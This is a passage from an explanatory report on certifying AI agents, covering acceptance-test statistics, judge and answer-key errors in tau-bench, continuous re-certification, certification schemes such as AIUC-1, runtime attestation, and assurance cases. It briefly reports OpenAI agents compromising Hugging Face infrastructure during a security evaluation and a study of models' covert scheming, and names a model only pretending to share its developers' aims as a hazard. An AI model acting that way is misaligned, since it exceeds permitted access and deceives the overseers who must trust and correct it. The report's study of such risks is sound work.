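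If the judge misses a fifth of all failures, an agent that fails 1% of the time appears to fail 0.8% of the time, and the zero-failure plan needs ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.008), or 373 runs instead of 299. The laboratory can correct for the missed failures with this modest increase in runs, provided it knows what fraction the judge misses.

A judge's detection rate is hard to measure because failures are rare. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A representative sample of 100 contains two defects, so missing one lowers the judge's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The remedy is to collect defects deliberately, say 40 of them, and correct for their overrepresentation when calculating overall accuracy. Even then, a judge that catches 32 of 40 known failures could plausibly have a true detection rate as low as two-thirds, so a cautious laboratory would make 448 runs.

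False alarms hurt the developer. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of good runs, a flawless agent looks the same as one at the 1% limit, and the 299-run plan rejects it 95% of the time. People can easily correct this by reading the handful of runs that the judge flags. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the hundreds of runs that nobody reads.

Bhardwaj recommends judging by fixed rules where possible, and otherwise averaging several verdicts from a model judge. Averaging helps if the judge's mistakes vary between readings, but not if it misreads "next Friday" the same way every time. Bhardwaj writes the measured pass rate as the probability that the agent is correct multiplied by the probability that the judge is correct. This formula omits the runs in which the agent fails but the judge passes it, and those runs matter most to a buyer.

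### When the test itself is wrong

The answer key can also be wrong. The airline part of tau-bench has 50 tasks, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a booking database. The agent passes if the final database matches the answer key. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited these tasks in *SABER*. In one task, about a delayed flight, the airline's policy allows a compensation voucher only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation. The customer wants neither, but the answer key requires the agent to issue a $150 voucher. An agent can therefore pass this task only by breaking the policy.

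Rabanser and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks in their audit and used only the remaining 26 for their own measurements. A separate audit in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found 25 faulty tasks. Nine had answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

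The two audits agreed on only 41 of the 50 tasks, so careful people differ over what counts as a faulty test. Kirgis and colleagues also asked two language models to find the faulty tasks. The models caught 92% and 96% of those in the manual audit, but about a third of one model's flags and a quarter of the other's were for tasks that the auditors considered sound. The maintainers of tau-bench have since released corrected task sets, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

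Researchers who compare models can tolerate some faulty tasks because every model faces the same ones, but such tasks are a much bigger problem in an acceptance plan. If 1% of the tasks have a wrong answer key, a flawless agent will seem to fail 1% of the time, and extra runs won't correct the error. To certify a failure rate of at most 0.1%, a laboratory needs a test set in which far fewer than one task in a thousand is faulty, which is hard to achieve when people write the tasks by hand.

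The laboratory could examine each failure and discard it if the task turns out to be faulty, but developers have an incentive to dispute only their failures. A plan that allows one failure in 473 runs is meaningless if the developer can persuade the laboratory to discard the second. A fair rule would set the grounds for discarding a task before testing begins and apply them to passes as well. The delivery example avoids most of these disputes because comparing two records requires no answer key.

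### What the bound covers

The calculation behind the 299 runs requires the runs to be independent, and BSI lists statistical independence among the assumptions of its plans. A tester can break that assumption without noticing. Suppose the laboratory writes 50 tasks and runs each six times, for a total of 300 runs, and the agent always fails on one kind of order, which makes up 1% of its work, and never fails otherwise. Repeating a task then adds no information, and the agent passes if none of the 50 tasks is of the bad kind. The probability of that is 0.99^50, or 61%, when the consumer's risk should have been 5%. Drawing a fresh task for every run avoids this problem. Bhardwaj points out that runs can also depend on each other because some model providers store answers and return them for identical inputs, and because a provider may update the model during a test.

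Independence matters again when a company combines certified agents. If a second agent checks every record that the first one writes, and each misses 1% of errors, both will miss only 0.01% if their misses are independent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying reliabilities to get such a figure, citing experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. In the worst case, the second agent catches nothing that the first one missed.

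Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim means little without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. For the seller's agent, a failure is a pair of records that differ. The operating conditions include the kinds of orders and the buyers' agents that the laboratory sampled for its runs. So a certificate based on simple orders for chairs gives no bound for orders of refrigerated food, however many runs the laboratory made.

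The evidence also applies only to the exact configuration tested. Pan and colleagues want developers to document every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and to retest the parts it affects, because the earlier results may no longer hold. If the seller's developer rewrites the agent's instructions a week after the test, the 299 runs tested the old agent, and someone has to decide how many to repeat.

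## The case for continuous re-certification

Advocates of continuous re-certification would issue certificates that last a short time, end early if any of a list of changes occurs, and lapse unless new evidence keeps arriving. Once an agent has a new model, new instructions and a steady stream of unfamiliar partners, its earlier test results may have little bearing on how it behaves now.

### Keeping a certificate current

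The certifier first records exactly what it tested. For the seller's agent, that means the model version, the developer's instructions, the tools with their descriptions, the temperature, and the program around the model, including any gate. For the files, the certifier can record a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if even one character of the file changes. A model the developer rents from another company is harder to identify exactly, so the certificate has to name a fixed version that the provider promises not to alter. A label like "latest" may point to a different model next week.

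The certifier and the developer then agree which changes require new tests. They might require the full acceptance plan for a new model or rewritten instructions, but only the fixed interface suite for a repair to the surrounding program. Treating every change equally would require as many runs for a corrected spelling mistake as for a new model. If the seller starts offering refrigerated food, the certifier adds runs on those orders. Small edits to the instructions are harder to classify, because nobody can tell from the wording alone how much they will affect the agent's behavior.

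Between changes, the certifier samples live runs. It might pick 100 encounters a week at random, obtain both companies' records and count the pairs that differ. The certifier must choose the encounters itself, because the developer could hand over the easy ones. Live runs involve the orders and partners that the agent actually meets, so nobody has to predict them. They can also expose problems that no trigger covers, such as a new version of a buyer's agent that writes dates differently.

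The certificate also specifies the consequences of failures in advance. A single order above the spending cap might suspend it at once, while a run of wrong dates might lead to a retest. The certifier publishes the certificate's current status (valid, under review, suspended or expired) in a register, which the buyer's software can check before opening a negotiation.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

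Frequent checks create a statistical problem. Suppose the certifier tests an unchanged and perfectly acceptable agent every week, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The probability of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95^52 = 93%

so nearly every good agent would get into trouble at some point. The certifier could bring the yearly figure down to 5% by allowing each weekly test a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%. But a test that strict will often miss an agent that really has got worse, partly because the certifier discards the earlier weeks' results each time.

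A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced for factory inspection in 1954, makes use of those results. The certifier keeps a running score that starts at zero. Every week it adds the number of failures and subtracts an allowance, here two, and it never lets the score fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + X_t − 2)

X_t is the number of failures among the 100 encounters in week t. An agent at the 1% limit averages one failure a week and an agent at 3% averages three, so the allowance is two, halfway between them. The score stays near zero for the first agent and climbs by about one a week for the second. The certifier raises an alarm when the score reaches 4.

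Suppose an agent fails 1, 0, 3, 2, 4 and 3 times in six successive weeks. Its score is then 0, 0, 1, 1, 3 and 4, which triggers the alarm in the sixth week. A rule that required five failures in a single week would not have triggered an alarm by then. The next table gives the average number of weeks until an alarm, assuming encounters are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Agent fails 1% of the time | Agent fails 2% of the time | Agent fails 3% of the time |
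|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more failures in one week | 13 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Five or more failures in one week | 291 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Running score of 4 or more | 577 | 14 | 4.4 |

The running score gives false alarms half as often as the five-failure rule and detects a worse agent sooner. For an agent that stays exactly at the limit, it gives a false alarm about once in eleven years, with about an 8% chance of one in the first year.

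Any such chart gives a false alarm eventually. An always-valid sequential test limits the probability of ever giving one. The certifier can use the ratio from Wald's test, which each failure multiplies by 3 and each success by 0.97/0.99. For an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1

The ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever having $20. If the certifier raises an alarm only when the ratio reaches 20, an agent at the limit has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over its whole life, no matter how often anyone checks.

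The drawback is that a good record slows the test down. After 1,000 encounters with five failures, the ratio is about 0.0000004. If the agent's failure rate then rises to 3%, the ratio takes about 14 weeks to reach 20, compared with about three from a fresh start. The certifier can start a new test every quarter and raise the threshold to 80, which keeps the total risk for the year at or below 5%.

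The chart looks like the better choice for a certificate, provided that an alarm leads to a retest rather than immediate suspension. Wald's test of 1% against 3% wrongly rejects an agent at 1% about one time in 20. If the certifier runs this test after every alarm, an agent that stays at the limit would lose its certificate about once every two centuries.

Repeated testing also gives bad agents more chances to pass. If the consumer's risk is 5% per test and an agent has twelve monthly releases, all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. Live sampling gives the certifier a second chance to catch a version that got through.

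### What existing schemes require

Four existing schemes each include some of these mechanisms. AIUC-1 is a private certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents. The other three are public: the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) change control plans for medical devices that use AI, the EU AI Act, and the Illinois law SB 315.

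| Scheme | Review on a schedule | Change that prompts a review | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Tests at least every three months, audit every year | Changes that the company itself has listed | AIUC and an auditor on schedule, the company after a change |
| FDA change control plans | No fixed renewal | A significant change outside the plan | The manufacturer inside the plan, the FDA outside it |
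| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Outside bodies' certificates last four or five years at most | A "substantial modification" | The provider or an outside body, depending on the system |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit every year from 2028 | A new or substantially modified model, which needs a report | An independent auditor on schedule, the developer for the report |

AIUC-1 comes closest to continuous re-certification. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the certificate lasts twelve months and stays valid only if technical testing continues at least every three months. Third parties test for problems including harmful answers, invented facts and unauthorized tool calls. The company must also document which changes to its system need formal approval, and test those changes itself before release. But if the company replaces the model the day after a quarterly test, nearly three months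 could pass before a third party tests the new one.

AIUC runs the technical tests, and a separate firm does the audit. Sensiba, one of the auditors, describes the audit as a review of production code, configuration and logs. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, reports in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that before AIUC tests an agent, AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's controls and help to close them. That probably improves the agent, but it also means that AIUC tests work it has helped to do.

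ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company, reports 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories for its agents, and KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 for a tool that interviews the firm's own staff. Neither number puts an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use, because many of the tests are attacks designed to provoke a failure. An agent that resists every hidden instruction may still confuse one Friday with another. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the certification is evidence of rigor but does not eliminate risk.

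In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser raises a more serious worry about incentives. AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and contributed to the 2008 crisis by inflating ratings. AIUC's founders answer that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. This gives AIUC a real reason to test rigorously, but only for agents it insures and harms the policy covers. Zeltser also notes that the vendor chooses which agent and tools to certify, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

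In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Their joint offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the accountants' existing report on a service company's general controls, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to agents, so evidence about an agent's behaviour still has to come from AIUC-1. Adding SOC 2 doesn't by itself shorten the three months between tests.

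The FDA's approach handles frequent updates better. A manufacturer normally needs the agency's permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan when it submits the device for review. Under FDA guidance, the plan should include a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

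A plan for the seller's agent might let the developer adopt the provider's next model as soon as it completes 473 fresh runs with at most one failure. The developer would then wait days instead of weeks for an update. Because the developer would be running the test itself, the certifier would want a full log.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, defined as a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count. Because the definition depends on a change's effects, somebody has to test the new version to find out whether it needs a new assessment. The rule covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants,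 so an agent that sells chairs would ordinarily fall outside it.

SB 315 applies to large developers of frontier models, the companies that supply the models inside such agents. Auditors check whether a company complies with its own published safety standards, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The law is stricter than AIUC-1 about independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) states that a new or substantially modified model requires a transparency report before deployment, but the audit remains annual. The audits concern catastrophic risks, so a developer could pass every audit and still release an update that makes thousands of ordering agents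 worse at handling dates.

### Finding out that an agent has changed

A trigger works only if the certifier learns of the change. Certifiers in other fields often rely on the certificate holder to tell them. *Changes that affect the certificate*, from the healthcare certification body AACI, describes a typical procedure, in which AACI reviews a change after being notified and then decides whether to audit again. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tells auditors to confirm that independent audits take place at least once a year and cover material changes such as new model architectures. A yearly audit may reveal an unreported change, but up to a year late. Even an honest developer may fail to report a change, because a model provider can alter a hosted model without telling its customers.

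Hardware can supply some of the missing evidence. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation began governing TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open specification that the security company OPAQUE developed with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, describes a TRACE record as a tamper-resistant receipt that links the environment where an agent ran to the software, the policies in force, and the classes of data and tools the agent used.

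TRACE builds on an internet standard for remote attestation, which divides the work among three parties. The machine that runs the agent is the "attester". Typically, its processor computes a hash of the loaded software and signs it with a key that the machine's operator can't extract. A "verifier" checks the signature and compares the hash with an approved value. The "relying party", in this case the certifier or the buyer's company, decides how to act on the result.

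With such records, the certifier could list the approved hashes and change the agent's status to "under review" as soon as a different one appeared, so the seller's developer could no longer rewrite the instructions unnoticed. If an order was disputed, the seller could also show that its spending gate was running when the order was placed. OPAQUE argues that written policies can't prove this, and cites a recent incident in which OpenAI agents compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

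A TRACE record can't show that the agent understood its partner. Even if both sides had kept perfect records, the buyer's agent would still have entered 10 April and the seller's agent 3 April. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, concedes that people may not always be able to predict how agents reason, but he claims that with TRACE they can control what agents are allowed to do and prove what the agents did.

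Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. If the seller's agent sends each conversation to a model on another company's servers, a record from the seller's machine can show that the call took place, but the certifier would need a record from the provider's machines to confirm which model answered. A matching hash also doesn't reveal changes in the agent's partners.

### Cost, privacy and late discovery

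At $5 to $15 a run, a developer who changes the agent's instructions every week and repeats the 299-run plan each time would spend between $78,000 and $233,000 a year. Releasing changes once a month cuts this to between $18,000 and $54,000. Live sampling adds little to the cost, because the two companies have already paid for those runs and a short program compares the records. The expense still falls hardest on small developers, since the number of runs depends on the certified limit and not on sales. Schellman says an AIUC-1 assessment takes four to eight weeks, which is too slow to repeat for every monthly release.

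Live records contain prices, addresses and customers' names, which companies are reluctant to give to a certifier. But the certifier can count mismatches without reading the records. The two companies can each write their record in an agreed format and hash it with a secret key they share. The certifier then compares the hashes, which are equal if the records match. Without the key, the certifier can't work out the contents by trying every plausible price and date.

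This doesn't work for stricter criteria that depend on reading the conversation. The companies could run an agreed model judge on their own machines and send out only its verdicts, with an attestation that they had used the right judge. The certifier would still need a way to measure how often that judge is wrong.

The hardest objection to answer is that live sampling finds failures only after they have done harm. The chart takes 4.4 weeks on average to detect an agent whose mismatch rate has risen to 3%. A buyer with 1,000 orders a month would have about 30 mismatches in that time, while the certified limit allows about ten. If the certifier compared the records of all this buyer's orders and updated the score after every hundred, the chart would raise the alarm after about 440 orders and 13 mismatches.

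Developers can reduce the harm further by giving a new version only a small share of the orders at first. They can also let it draft replies to real messages without sending them. This works less well for negotiations, because the buyer's agent is responding to the old version, so the test doesn't show how the conversation would have gone with the new one.

Continuous re-certification does little about failures that are both rare and severe. Suppose an agent orders 4,000 chairs instead of 40 once in every 100,000 encounters. A certifier that samples 100 encounters a week would see such an order about once every 19 years, whereas the company would learn of it much sooner, when the chairs were delivered.

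## The case that testing alone cannot justify a certificate

A laboratory could test for the 4,000-chair order before anyone relies on the agent. To show with 95% confidence that such orders occur in fewer than one encounter in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 runs without one. At $5 to $15 a run, the test would cost $1.5 million to $4.5 million. Engineers who assess software for aircraft and nuclear reactors met this problem decades ago, in fields where failures kill people and the permitted failure rates are far lower. Many concluded that no affordable test can show that software is safe enough for such uses, so a certificate has to rest on other evidence as well.

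### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would take, using the example of a system allowed a one-in-a-billion (10^-9) probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10^10 hours, on average, before it fails.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
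|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure is weak evidence of the true rate, so a credible test would take even longer. The requirement is more reasonable than it sounds, because even at 10^-9 failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to an estimate quoted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

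A reliability growth model fits a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers fix bugs one by one, and extends the curve to predict the rate of the latest version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix, 11% after the second and 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each fix divides the rate by about four, so the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the last bugs are so rare that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear at ten inputs a second.

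Littlewood and Strigini report the same diminishing returns from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Reliability growth models also usually assume that fixes work. But a bad fix can make a program worse, and the only way to rule that out by testing is to run the new version for a long time.

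### Programs that fail together

Hardware engineers build very reliable systems from mediocre parts by installing spares. The software equivalent is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the system follow the majority. Suppose each program fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion (3 × (10^-6)²). A system that runs once a second would then fail in about one hour in 90 million. Without independence, Butler and Finelli can only place the hourly probability of failure between zero and about 1%.

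Testing can't show whether programs this reliable fail independently, because joint failures are too rare to observe. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. That is hundreds of times more often than if they failed independently, yet a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Independence can be tested for less reliable programs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, found many more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently, and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

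Separately built systems sometimes fail together because their teams made the same mistake. Littlewood and Strigini add that they can also fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of orders contain an awkward date, and two separately built agents each misread half of those dates at random and make no other errors. Each agent fails on 0.5% of orders. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.0025% as the share of orders on which both fail, but the actual share is 0.25%, a hundred times as high.

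This matters whenever one AI system checks another. A telecoms engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wants one AI system to produce the guardrails and another to produce what they guard, for the same reason that developers shouldn't test their own code. Separation makes shared mistakes less likely, but some inputs, such as awkward dates, are difficult for both systems.

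### What other evidence can add

If testing falls short, perhaps other evidence can fill the gap. Littlewood and Strigini examined several kinds, beginning with a record of working without failure. For an observer who starts with almost no opinion about a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, they derive

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of surviving a million. An observer can conclude from the test that the system has an even chance of surviving a million hours only if they believed something close to that beforehand. In one example, the observer put the chance at 46% before the test.

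A developer's track record helps even less. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, the same kind of reasoning puts the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes in ten attempts. "Success" here means that the system really was ultra-reliable, which is hard to know. Mathematical proofs are stronger, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings. For example, a proof that a gate never passes an order above 100 units doesn't establish what counts as a unit.

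Combining these sources supports a stronger conclusion than any one of them does. The observer can use the track record to form a prior belief and then update it with the test results. But a track record and a test of ordinary length each add only modest confidence, so together they still fall well short of showing a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini stood by that conclusion in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, but objected to readers inferring a universal numerical limit from the original paper. What an assessor can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and the main doubts had become whether the simulation was realistic and whether the test could reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

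### How far this carries over to agents

The million-year figure is for a system that receives ten inputs a second and takes as long to test as to use. Butler and Finelli show that a rarely used system needs far less time if testers can run it quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time falls to 32 years for a system used once an hour, and to 16 days for one used once a month. They doubted that this would help much, because flight controls are never used so rarely, and rarely used systems usually take longer to process each input.

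An ordering agent is a better fit. It may handle only a few encounters an hour, and the laboratory can run thousands of copies at once. If an encounter takes ten minutes and the laboratory runs 10,000 pairs in parallel, it can complete three million encounters in 50 hours. If none of them fails, the zero-failure formula supports a limit of one failure per million encounters.

Copies save time but not money. The table assumes that a run costs $10 for a long negotiation on a leading model and 3 cents for a short, simple task. Bhardwaj paid about 3 cents per run in the *AgentAssay* experiments.

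| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free runs | Cost at $10 a run | Cost at 3 cents a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30,000 | $90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3 million | $9,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $30 million | $90,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | $3 billion | $9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $30 billion | $90 million |

A developer with $100,000 could demonstrate a limit of about one in 3,300 at the higher price and one in 1.1 million at the lower. Either limit would be low enough for wrong delivery dates, since even at one in 3,300, a buyer with 1,000 orders a month would see at most about four mismatches a year.

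Orders for 4,000 chairs are harder to rule out by testing, especially if the agent is widely used. A developer with 1,000 such buyers handles 12 million encounters a year, so even a failure rate of one in a million would mean a dozen disastrous orders a year. To keep the annual chance of even one below 10%, the agent would have to fail less than once in about 114 million encounters. Demonstrating that would cost $10 million at 3 cents a run and $3.4 billion at $10 a run.

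A laboratory could bring its costs closer to the lower price by using a crude simulated buyer, but it would then face the problem described in the retrospective. Suppose one real order in 10,000 is a kind the simulator never produces. The agent could get all of those orders wrong, so no number of simulated runs can support a failure limit of one in a million.

### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

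Safety engineers respond to these limits by writing an assurance case, an argument that uses evidence to justify claims about a system. They usually call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. An assurance case starts with an explicit claim because, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) notes, no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

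Suppose the buyer's company wants to claim that its agent orders more than 100 chairs in fewer than one encounter in a million. The company puts a gate between the model and the ordering tool, and supports the claim with four smaller claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent can place orders only through the gate | Analysis of the design and access rights |
| The gate refuses any order above 100 chairs | A fixed test suite and a code review |
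| The model proposes such an order in fewer than one encounter in 1,000 | 3,000 failure-free runs |
| The gate has worked in use | Logs of the orders it refused |

Nobody has to run three million encounters, because most of the argument relies on a short conventional program. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend this design for AI systems in general. They consider testing alone insufficient for "anything more than everyday risks". In ordinary critical systems, engineers supplement testing with a thorough understanding of how the software works, which they can't have for a learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can assure. In the later *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they call the goal "safe use of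 AI" rather than "safe AI".

The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, followed a similar course. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that the reactor's software protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and statistical testing after licensing supported it.

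A gate can't reliably catch wrong dates in free conversation, but testing can show whether they are rare enough to tolerate. Severe failures in free text are the difficult cases. If the agent gives up the company's right to a refund in one polite sentence, no simple gate will catch it, and tests can't show that it happens less than once in 100 million encounters.

Aviation offers some evidence against the sceptics. Its guidelines set no numerical failure rate for software, because their drafters found no method of estimating one that deserved enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini described the result as certification by "some other, insufficient method". Yet Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its specification. They attribute the failures that did occur to poor requirements,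 as in the Boeing 737 crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Careful engineering can evidently produce software that is more reliable than anyone could demonstrate beforehand. But aircraft engineers can review their code line by line, and nobody can review a language model that way, so aviation's record supports trust in the gate, whose code can be reviewed, much more than trust in the agent.

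### Prior evidence in numbers

An assessor may feel confident in a design without being able to put exact numbers on that confidence. Bishop and colleagues developed a conservative Bayesian method for this situation. The assessor makes one statement, for example 99% confidence that the system fails on no more than one demand in 2,000. The method then assumes the worst set of beliefs consistent with that statement. If x is the doubt (1%) and y the claimed limit (0.05%), the probability of failure on the next demand is at most

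x + y − xy

or about 1.05%. This is far above the claimed limit because, in the worst case, the 1% of doubt stands for a system that always fails. Such a system can't survive even one test. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst-case figure drops to 0.057%.

The failure rate the assessor can claim never drops below 0.05%, however long the test, because the assessor has said nothing about lower rates. To claim a lower rate, the assessor could assign some probability to the system having no faults. That is reasonable for a gate with 100 lines of code, but hardly for a language model.

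Fifty runs were enough mainly because the assessor started at 99%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives an example in which the assessor starts with less and wants a 99% chance that the system will handle the next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. If the assessor commits to only a few features of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000. At $10 a run, this caution adds at least $340,000 to the bill.

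A failure during the test raises the required number of demands again. With the simpler prior, one failure doubles it to 9,229, on the cautious assumption that the fix changed nothing. That assumption would also be sensible when developers respond to a failed run by rewriting a prompt.

Poor records can undermine the method. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a self-driving car's monitor, which can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. If the log doesn't distinguish these errors, an assessor who tries to be cautious can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. An ordering agent's log should therefore distinguish a wrong date from a wrong quantity.

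### Weak premises in long arguments

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) presents an illustrative safety case for a frontier AI system. Its top-level claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under this claim, the case addresses two hazards: the model may help people build weapons of mass destruction, or it may only pretend to share its developers' aims. For each, it sets out controls during development, at release and afterwards, and supports them with evidence from published research.

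In one of the cited studies, OpenAI and Apollo Research report that a training method cut covert scheming by models from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but a rate just under 1% is far from enough to support a claim about catastrophe, so the argument has to rest mostly on the other controls. A reader who sees only a diagram of claims, each with a reference beneath it, could easily miss this.

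Feakins and colleagues recognize that a safety case can merely rubber-stamp a decision, which safety engineers call "paper safety." In one published framework, they found the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack resting directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They also discuss a critic, Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. In response, they propose building the case throughout development, so that it can still change the design.

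Weak premises are harder to find in a long safety case. A safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). A long list of evidence can also look stronger than it is, since different kinds of evidence may share an assumption. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) adds that the usual notations leave the logic of the claims to the analyst.

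The chair example contains a premise of this kind. Suppose a seller lists chairs in lots of 100. The buyer's agent orders a quantity of 40, the gate compares 40 with its limit of 100 and lets the order through, and 4,000 chairs arrive. The gate met its specification, but the argument failed because it depended on the unstated premise that the quantity field counts chairs.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose that every step in the argument should be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Under that rule, the company couldn't go from "the gate refuses quantities above 100" to "the gate refuses any order above 100 chairs" without stating what the quantity field counts and getting evidence of this from every seller. The rule exposes the missing premise only if somebody checks the step carefully enough to see that it doesn't follow.

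Somebody also has to keep checking the certificate's premises. Traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable product, stable evidence and changes that people manage, and *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that autonomous AI systems challenge all three assumptions. A new seller can make the premise about quantities false even if the agent and the gate stay the same. The certifier may never hear of that seller, but the buyer's staff will, so it would help to print the premises on the certificate for the staff to read.

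## Can variation between identical runs be removed?

The first of the five assumptions behind conformance testing is that responses repeat. Engineers can now make an agent's underlying model respond identically to identical input, which slows the model somewhat. But the model's response is guaranteed to repeat only when the input is exactly the same, and a working agent almost never receives the same input twice.

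### Where the variation comes from

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) distinguishes the points at which variation can enter an agent's work. The most obvious is the choice of tokens. In the paper's example, a customer-support agent has a 64% chance of looking up the order, a 20% chance of escalating the case, a 14% chance of asking a question and a 2% chance of denying the request. The software chooses using a number from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. If nothing else changes, a tester who fixes the seed can repeat every choice without lowering the temperature.

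The agent's surroundings also change between runs. An inventory database may list 50 chairs on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and fixing the random seed can't prevent that. Testers can record the database's answers during one run and replay them in the next, but this fails when the agent sends a query that wasn't recorded.

Numerical differences in the model's own calculations are harder to spot. They can change an agent's answer at temperature zero, with every tool frozen.

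### How other users' traffic changes an answer

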